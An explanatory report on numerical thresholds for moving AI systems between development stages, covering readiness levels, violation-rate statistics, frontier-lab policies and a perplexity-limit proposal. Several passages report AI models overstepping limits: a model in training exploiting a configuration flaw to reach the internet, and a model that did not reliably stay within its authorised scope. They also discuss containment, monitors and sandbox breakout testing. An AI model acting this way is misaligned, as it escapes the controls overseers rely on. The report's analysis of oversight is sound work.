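# Numerical thresholds for advancing AI systems between development stages

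## What is an advancement threshold, and what must it specify?

Developers of advanced AI systems tend to release them in stages. A stage is a phase of development or use with its own permissions and scale. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), then the company's employees use it for practical work, and finally outside people and organisations get access. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

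An advancement threshold is a measured value that a system must reach before it may enter the next stage. Some proposals would use such a number to decide much of what reviewers now decide by judgement. For instance, the system might advance after 30 days without breaking a constraint, or once some method of explanation accounts for 95% of its decisions. One attraction is that people set the number before they know the result. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a risk limit chosen in advance leaves less room for this. They add that such a limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

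### Origins in engineering

The practice is older than modern AI. NASA and DARPA, the US defence research agency, rate technologies by technology readiness level. The standard scale runs from 1 (the basic principles have been observed) to 9 (the technology has worked in real operation). NASA published a white paper on the levels in 1995, and engineers have since adapted them many times. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts them to autonomous systems in space, and *RAIL* (2026) presents software that automatically assigns readiness levels to AI projects.

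Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, brought the scale to machine learning, where they thought development was typically rushed. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, then described ten levels, from 0 (first principles) to 9 (deployment), each with its own review. At Level 0, the head of the research team alone judges whether an idea is sound. Engineers join the review panel at Level 3, and by Level 8 it represents everyone with a stake in the product. The Level 8 panel reviews the evidence for every technical and product requirement, and the level ends with a decision on whether to deploy. A system takes the level of its least mature component, so a finished model cannot make up for an untested data pipeline. After deployment, any change to a component sends the system back to Level 7 (integration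 with existing software) or earlier. If users need explanations of the model's decisions, developers must test at Level 6 whether those explanations are faithful, meaning that they identify what caused the decision rather than merely sound plausible.

Lavin and colleagues leave each project to set pass marks in its own requirements document. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* comes closer to a numerical gate. It recommends that projects set "probabilistic acceptance thresholds" before deployment and write a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for review at key decision points.

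Readiness levels measure maturity. More ability is simply progress for a rocket engine or a tumour classifier, but it can make a general-purpose AI model more dangerous. So AI developers have mostly written a different kind of threshold.

### Capability, risk and advancement

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it reviewed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means that the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by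 itself, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Because of that possibility, and regardless of how well Astra behaved, the company tightened its controls on test environments, network access and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) before settling the question, and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

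An advancement threshold applies later, when the safeguards are in place and someone has to decide whether they and the system's behaviour are good enough to give the system more freedom. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research sandboxes. A company could require that a fixed number of such attempts all fail before a model leaves the research stage. Reaching an advancement threshold gives the developer permission to proceed, whereas reaching a capability threshold removes that permission until the developer has done more. If nobody runs the test, the system stays at its current stage under an advancement threshold, but the developer is free to continue under a capability threshold.

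A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, whatever the system's abilities. Koessler and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Risk thresholds directly address the harms people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold could inform an advancement threshold in the same way, since the number of violations a company can tolerate depends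 on the harm each might do.

The terminology is not settled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, defines a capability threshold as a combination of capabilities and adequate mitigations, but cautions that others use the term for capabilities alone. The term is used here in that narrower sense. Most of the experts agreed that different thresholds are needed for deciding whether to look more closely at a system, add protections, pause, or deploy.

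### An agent on trial

Suppose a company has built an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. In a restricted trial, the agent takes 10,000 actions a day for 30 days, a total of 300,000. The company will release it more widely if it meets two thresholds. It must commit no violations, which are actions that break a constraint written down before the trial. It must also reach 95% interpretability coverage, which is the share of a model's decisions, activity or performance that an explanation method accounts for. After the wider release, the agent will take 10 million actions a day, matching the trial's total in about 43 minutes.

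The first threshold concerns what the agent did, and the second concerns how well people understand why. The second is meant to catch dangers that have not yet shown in behaviour, but present methods may not be able to do this. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

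### What the company has to write down

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a good test of whether a risk threshold is specific enough: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same determination. An advancement threshold should pass this test too. If two teams can apply the threshold to the same trial logs and reach opposite verdicts, it is not specific enough. To prevent that, the company has to specify eight things, and its two short phrases specify very few of them.

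| To settle | Open in "no violations in 30 days" | Open in "95% interpretability coverage" |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | Which constraints apply; whether a blocked attempt counts | What makes a decision "explained" |
| Unit and exposure | Actions, tasks or hours; how many offered a chance to break a constraint | Whether the 95% is a share of decisions, internal activity or performance |
| System version | Whether a new prompt, tool or model update restarts the trial | Whether the model under study is the one for release |
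| Trial conditions | Tasks, permissions, users and supervision | The inputs on which the method ran |
| Estimator | A raw count, or one corrected for missed violations | An average, or the figure for the worst-explained type of decision |
| Confidence | How sure the company must be that the true rate is low | The margin of error around 95% |
| Window | Which 30 days, and how many attempts | The period that supplies the sample |
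| Consequences | Release or review after a pass; repair, restart or rollback after a failure | Whether 94% blocks release, and who may waive it |

The aviation limit is much more specific in the first two rows, because it states the event (a failure that prevents safe flight and landing) and the unit (the flight-hour).

The event being counted needs a detailed definition. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, uses a scoring rule that counts a violation only if the task states the constraint and the record shows the breach. Running ordinary commands from an administrator's account does not by itself break a rule against administrator access. Writing temporary files outside the allowed directory is not a violation either, but putting a required output there is. Suppose the agent on trial writes a temporary file outside the directory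 in one of every hundred actions. It has committed no violations under this scoring rule, but 3,000 under a literal reading of "stay in the allowed directory".

Exposure, the number of actions, tasks or hours in which a violation could have occurred, causes a similar problem. The violation rate is violations divided by exposure. If 99 in 100 of the trial's 300,000 actions only read files that the agent is free to read, the agent had only 3,000 chances to break a constraint. The company will be tempted to count all 300,000 actions, but a clean record over 3,000 chances is far weaker evidence than one over 300,000. Counting by task changes the figure again, since the trial covers 6,000 tasks at 50 actions each.

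*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) warns that a model running on a provider's servers can change its behaviour while its identifier stays the same, so even the identifier and the date together do not fully identify the version on trial. An agent also consists of more than its model, and NASA wants projects to keep versions of prompts, guardrails, tool definitions and evaluation data as well. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions on day 12, the company needs a rule about whether the first twelve days still count. Lavin and colleagues send changed systems back for integration tests, so by analogy those days would not count.

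Thirty days is an odd way to measure a trial, because a month without a server outage contains no evidence about how the agent behaves in one. *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends that teams end a trial only when they have seen the system handle every meaningful type of input, which can take days for busy processes and weeks for rare ones. This is one engineer's advice and no study backs it, but the reasoning is sound. The window also needs a rule on repeat attempts, because a company that is allowed to restart the count after every violation will probably get a clean month eventually.

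The estimator is the procedure that turns the trial record into the number compared with the threshold. The simplest estimator counts the violations in the log, which works only if the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor misses half of the violations, some agents that broke the rules will have a count of zero.

Specialists have not agreed on what should happen when a system crosses a threshold. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought that the company should disclose it, but they differed on what the company should do beyond that and notifying key stakeholders. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Under their advice, if the agent passed, it would go to a release review in which the number would be one piece of evidence.

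### Two kinds of error

A trial can produce a false pass, which lets an unsafe system advance, or a false block, which holds back a safe one. Both terms require a line between safe and unsafe. Suppose the company can tolerate one violation a day after release, when the system will take 10 million actions a day. An agent that breaks a constraint once in a million actions then has ten times the tolerable rate of one in 10 million. It would still complete a 300,000-action trial without a violation about three times in four, if violations occur independently and at a constant rate. A single scoring error can cause a false block, such as when a scorer mistakes a harmless temporary file for a breach on day 29.

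With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule produces fewer false passes but more false blocks, and a looser rule does the reverse. A false block hurts the developer, who loses revenue and time, and the customers who would have benefited, while a false pass may harm people who never chose to use the agent. That is a reason for the view, common among the experts in the survey, that AI companies should not set thresholds alone.

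The usual tool for controlling false passes is an upper confidence bound, which is the highest violation rate still compatible with the observed record at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, it is the highest violation rate at which an agent would still have at least a 5% chance of producing a record as good as the observed one or better. (This 95% is unrelated to the 95% in the coverage threshold.) Even a clean record leaves the bound above zero. For 300,000 actions without a violation, the bound is about one violation in 100,000 actions.

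With such a bound, the company can replace "no violations" with a rule that the agent advances only if the upper bound is below the tolerable rate. If the trial resembles the release and the monitor catches every violation, the confidence level ensures that an agent whose true rate is at or above that limit passes at most 5% of the time. How often the rule blocks a safe agent depends mainly on the length of the trial. A trial of 300,000 actions is too short for any agent to pass at a limit of one violation in 10 million actions.

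## Which numerical thresholds are used or proposed today?

In late 2026, large AI developers still decide mainly by judgement whether a model may advance. Most of the numbers under discussion instead govern how quickly a company may build its next model and how capable that model may become.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI uses different protections in the three stages it described on 18 November 2026: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It is least sure of a model's alignment (how far the model pursues what its developers intend) during research, so it relies on containment and monitoring at that stage. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines isolate it further, and network barriers cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

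Some of that containment ends once employees start using the model for their work. They can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on monitors that watch for attempts to bypass security restrictions or send data out.

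At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This criterion has no number, so two reviewers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the verdict. IT之家 reports two figures from the same OpenAI post. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training had used a configuration flaw to reach the internet. Neither figure is a threshold for advancing a model, although a company could turn the first into one by refusing to train any model that it cannot stop within a set time.

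There is a good reason to state alignment requirements in words rather than numbers: the alignment a company needs depends on the strength of its other protections. A model of doubtful alignment may be acceptable in a sealed sandbox but not on an employee's computer. A single numerical threshold for alignment would be too strict for the sandbox or too lax for the computer. Separate thresholds for each stage would avoid this, but the company would have to justify more numbers.

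When a threshold is stated in words rather than numbers, outsiders learn little from the result. For example, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its November post, OpenAI cites the model as one it held back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards".

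These accounts describe the type of failure and the outcome, but not how many tests the model took, how often it exceeded its authority, how serious the lapses were, or what failure rate would have been acceptable. The description would fit a model that exceeded its authority in one task out of ten, and might also fit one that did so in one out of 10,000. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how a model behaved in tests, which is the kind of decision an advancement threshold is supposed to produce. But if the next model passes, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it behaves better or the reviewers have relaxed their standard for "reliably".

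OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities take the same form. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks associated with a model's High capability to be "sufficiently minimized" before release. One internal report covers whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and a second, added in 2025, covers whether the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

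OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a numerical threshold by stating that the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such an estimate becomes a threshold only when the company also states the highest probability it will accept.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

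In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety plans and issues a risk report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. If he is right, Anthropic could also change any number in the policy after seeing the result.

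One of the policy's capability thresholds is a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Anthropic defines as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In November 2026, METR published an outside measurement relevant to this threshold, after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

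Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2 depends on how one reads that result:

| Decision rule | Figure compared with 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best estimate | 1.9 | Not crossed |
| Treat as crossed unless the evidence rules it out | 2.8 (upper end) | Crossed |
| Treat as crossed only once the evidence establishes it | 1.5 (lower end) | Not crossed |

Mowshowitz reports in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to tell exactly how much, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would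 provide its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. The middle rule in the table is the cautious one because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that has not chosen a rule in advance can pick the one that suits it after seeing the estimate.

The figure also depends on what the evaluators count. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so counting only that part would give a lower figure than counting acceleration from any cause. Staff estimates are far higher. The Indian Express reports that in METR's informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Some of this gap is expected, because a researcher who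 writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. A threshold of "twice as fast" is therefore of little use unless the company specifies what must double.

### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different type of number, the length of a waiting period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) and would let a government agency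 lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic is starting with 14 days and may extend that later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A waiting period is easy to verify, but any model passes it once enough time has gone by. Under this rule alone, the company could find serious faults on day 10 and still deploy the model on day 15. The trial in the running example also has a set period, but adds a condition on what the agent does during it. Amodei's other proposals would supply some conditions of that kind, including a government power to block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk, though deciding what is unacceptable is again a matter of judgement. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the power and thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment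 is so immature.

The wording "perhaps 60 to 90 days" suggests a starting point more than the result of a calculation. Lifland has tried to work out what the days would achieve. He modelled a rule that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a company's models, which he calls a generous assumption:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
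|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions and depend on the structure of his model, but a regulator can use them to compare the burden of each extra day with the delay it might bring. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and recommends a longer waiting period.

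Lifland's model also shows that a long delay to one activity can slow overall progress only slightly. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the initial training on a huge body of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring in that time and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure he suspects is slightly too low. On this estimate, the postponement slows progress much less than a standing 14-day rule. It mainly gave Anthropic time for security work. The decision to end the delay is again a matter of judgement, because Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

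### What the law requires

Existing law sets no numerical threshold that an AI system must meet to advance to the next stage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define their own risk tiers and justify the level of risk they accept. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. The act defines a catastrophe as an incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

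Companies therefore write the standards they report against. OpenAI published its governance framework to explain how its practices fit the California act and the EU code. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its own policy. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one version for the law and another for real use. He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that legislators can specify one that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. A numerical criterion would make gaming harder, provided the company did not also choose the number and how to measure it.

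### The perplexity proposal

The most detailed proposal for a shared number came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November 2026. He wants AI companies to agree limits based partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text held out from its training. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens:

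log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens at three successive positions. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.30, and dividing by −3 gives a log-perplexity of about 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

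Pachocki published values for several OpenAI models. The middle two columns below follow from the formula if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
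|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model in use when the mathematics results began | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

He supports the measure by arguing that pretraining creates a model's general intelligence, while later training and prompting mostly draw out abilities the model already has. New abilities have repeatedly appeared as prediction error fell. Prediction error also remains measurable across generations of models, whereas benchmarks go out of date. Those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give those early models most of today's tests.

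He reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and warns that its part in pretraining research could suddenly speed up progress. OpenAI's models went quickly from attempting open mathematical problems to solving them one after another, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to match it. A limit on log-perplexity would apply whether the improvement came from people, AI or more computing power.

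Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once the milestone was reached, the companies would agree on the next limit and the condition for crossing it. The proposal pairs a capability threshold (the limit) with an advancement threshold (the milestone).

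Neither part has a value yet. Pachocki expects new capabilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. They say the criteria for going beyond the first threshold should focus on monitorability, but give no figure for either. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the limits as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

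The milestone will probably be harder to write than the limit. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors could exist but work badly, so companies would have to agree on how much misbehaviour it must catch, in which models, and how to check. They would face the same questions about events, exposure and confidence that the company in the running example has to settle for its agent.

### Objections to perplexity as a limit

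The first of four weaknesses Pachocki lists is that companies cannot easily compare their figures, because they train on different data and test on different text. The published values measure how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company chose because it relies on those numbers most. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same objection applies to any company whose models specialise in something other than code.

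Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause another problem because log-perplexity measures error per token. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a file into 250 tokens and another's cuts it into 200. If both companies' models predict the file equally well, with a total error of 200, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second 1.00. A rule that stops models below 0.90 would then stop only the first. The problem may even affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. In thezvi, Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

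Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible when companies cooperate. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and already used the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead. That measure converts the total error to bits by dividing it by ln 2, then divides the result by the length of the text in bytes, so both companies in the example above would score 0.29. This solves the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need a test set that none of them had trained on and that did not favour one company's kind of data.

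A second weakness is that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody could have predicted from it that strong mathematical ability would appear near 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is quoted in thezvi as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Pachocki agrees that the capabilities were not foreseeable and treats this as a reason for caution, since the next fall in error may bring abilities that nobody is testing for. That is a fair argument for stopping somewhere, but it does not help in choosing between 0.74 and 0.70. Deriving a limit from tolerable harm would require a known relation between log-perplexity and harm, and the only evidence so far is a short list of capabilities that happened to appear at particular values.

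Mowshowitz questions even the relation between log-perplexity and past capabilities. Log-perplexity and mathematical ability both improved over time, as nearly everything about these models did, so their correlation does not establish that one produced the other. One way to test this would be to compare the abilities of models with similar log-perplexity but different later training.

Pachocki's third weakness is that the measure misses advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to reasoning and training after pretraining. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed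 most of that progress. Companies that reached a limit would also have a reason to move their effort from pretraining to methods that the measure misses.

This is the most serious objection to using log-perplexity alone. The proposal to combine log-perplexity with other evaluations only partly answers the objection, because those evaluations would have to catch everything that log-perplexity misses. Log-perplexity also does not measure conduct. Two agents built on the same base model share its log-perplexity, even if only one has learned to respect its constraints.

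The fourth weakness is that the lowest possible log-perplexity, or floor, is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above zero. A model's log-perplexity is the sum of this floor and the model's avoidable error. If the floor for OpenAI's codebase were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. Pachocki warns that near the floor, small gains in the score correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Limits at equal intervals would then allow increasingly large jumps in capability when companies most need small steps.

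The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the worry that the curve's shape might also be partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that there is little held-out data. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that an artefact is possible but unlikely. If limits are only a few hundredths apart, though, companies would have to publish the margin of error with each score.

Despite these faults, some people outside OpenAI support the measure. Cotra considers it a natural quantity to track and set limits on. A colleague of hers at METR, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, is not sure it is the right basis for limits but prefers it to computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike a cap on computing power, a cap on prediction error would account for such gains when they are made in pretraining.

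Mowshowitz wants every major developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders cannot yet compare them across companies, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. He reports that Anthropic prefers evaluations of specific capabilities but has not named a concrete alternative measure. He notes that securities law may prevent Anthropic from publishing its figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

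## How can the number be derived from the harm it should prevent?

A violation rate is easier to connect to harm than log-perplexity, because each violation is an event that may cause damage. A company can justify a limit on the rate by working backwards from a tolerable amount of harm, comparing the agent with whoever does the job now, weighing the consequences of a false pass against those of a false block, or asking experts and the public.

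### Working backwards from tolerable harm

Suppose society can tolerate one severe incident from the agent in ten years, such as the permanent loss of a hospital's patient records, and that one violation in 10,000 leads to such an incident. The agent may then commit 10,000 violations in ten years, or 1,000 a year. After the wider release it will take 3.65 billion actions a year, so the tolerable rate is 1,000 in 3.65 billion, or about 2.7 in 10 million. The general formula is:

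tolerable violation rate = H / (p × N)

H is the tolerable number of severe incidents a year, p is the probability that a violation leads to one, and N is the number of actions a year. People can choose H and plan N, but they have to estimate p. If p is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer:

| Violations that lead to severe harm (p) | Tolerable violations a year | Tolerable rate | Average per day |
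|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.7 in 100 million | 0.27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 in 10 million | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 in 1 million | 27 |

An agent that breaks a constraint once in a million actions would meet the limit in the bottom row, but its rate would be nearly four times the limit in the middle row and about 36 times the limit in the top row.

The company may not be able to tell from experience which row is right. Suppose it has investigated 1,000 earlier violations and none led to severe harm. Even if each violation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe harm, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 did, so the company cannot rule out the strictest row.

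A single value of p also averages over violations that differ in risk. Perhaps one violation in 100 deletes data, one deletion in 100 is severe, and the other violations are harmless. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the company would do better to limit deletions to ten a year and worry less about total violations. If it limited only the total, an update that halved violations but tripled deletions would look like an improvement.

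The limit of "one incident in ten years" is an average. If incidents occur independently at that rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one in any given decade. The limit also covers only one agent, so if ten companies release similar agents under the same limit, society should expect one incident a year. If customers start using the agent twice as much, its violation rate has to halve to keep the harm constant.

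### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from a target for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident per 10 million hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divides the target equally among them, so each is limited to one per billion flight-hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 plane-years.

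The calculation for the agent does not divide the tolerable harm into shares this way, but assigns all of it to violations. The agent could also cause a severe incident while obeying every written constraint, or because a user misused it. If violations may account for only a tenth of the tolerable harm, the limit falls from 1,000 violations a year to 100.

Regulators can also set one limit for several hazards together. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million later replaced them. The total rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch company could now accept more of one hazard if it reduced another.

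The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its safety goals on harm to people. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person living nearby already faces from other accidents. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives background death rates of about 50 in 100,000 a year for accidents and 200 in 100,000 for cancer, so the goals limit the added risk to roughly 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for death from cancer.

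Reactor designers have difficulty calculating deaths among the neighbours, so the NRC added goals for events that would come before those deaths. Damage to the reactor core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. A reactor exactly at both limits would have one large early release for every ten cases of core damage. That ratio serves the same purpose as the agent's one severe incident per 10,000 violations.

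The NRC took years to settle these figures. According to its own history, it published a draft for comment in February 1982, began a two-year evaluation in March 1983, and issued the final policy in August 1986. The policy was not a regulation, and the commissioners later told their staff to state in it that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

Britain's nuclear regulator also requires operators to make any risk between its two limits, one in 10,000 and one in a million a year, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That means reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule dates from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call it vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation.

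Under ALARP, the agent could need further safeguards even after passing the threshold. Suppose violations are unacceptable above 2.7 in 10 million actions and broadly acceptable below a hundredth of that. An agent with a rate of one in 10 million falls between these limits and would cause about 0.037 severe incidents a year. If each incident costs $100 million, and a confirmation step before deletions would halve the rate, the step would prevent about $1.8 million of damage a year. ALARP would require the step if it cost $200,000 a year, but probably not if it cost $50 million. A single advancement threshold of 2.7 in 10 million would allow the agent to advance without the step at either cost.

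A company that copies its limit from another industry could defend almost any number by choosing the right precedent. Many regulators do use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year, perhaps because they copied one another. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

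### Can anyone estimate the harm?

Nuclear engineers can connect core damage to deaths because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails and estimate how often each occurs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why this method transfers badly to advanced AI. A general-purpose system works in open-ended conditions, so nobody can list its failures in advance. Much of the harm also depends on what attackers, victims and defenders do. The participants saw benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how often people will use it or how much damage will result.

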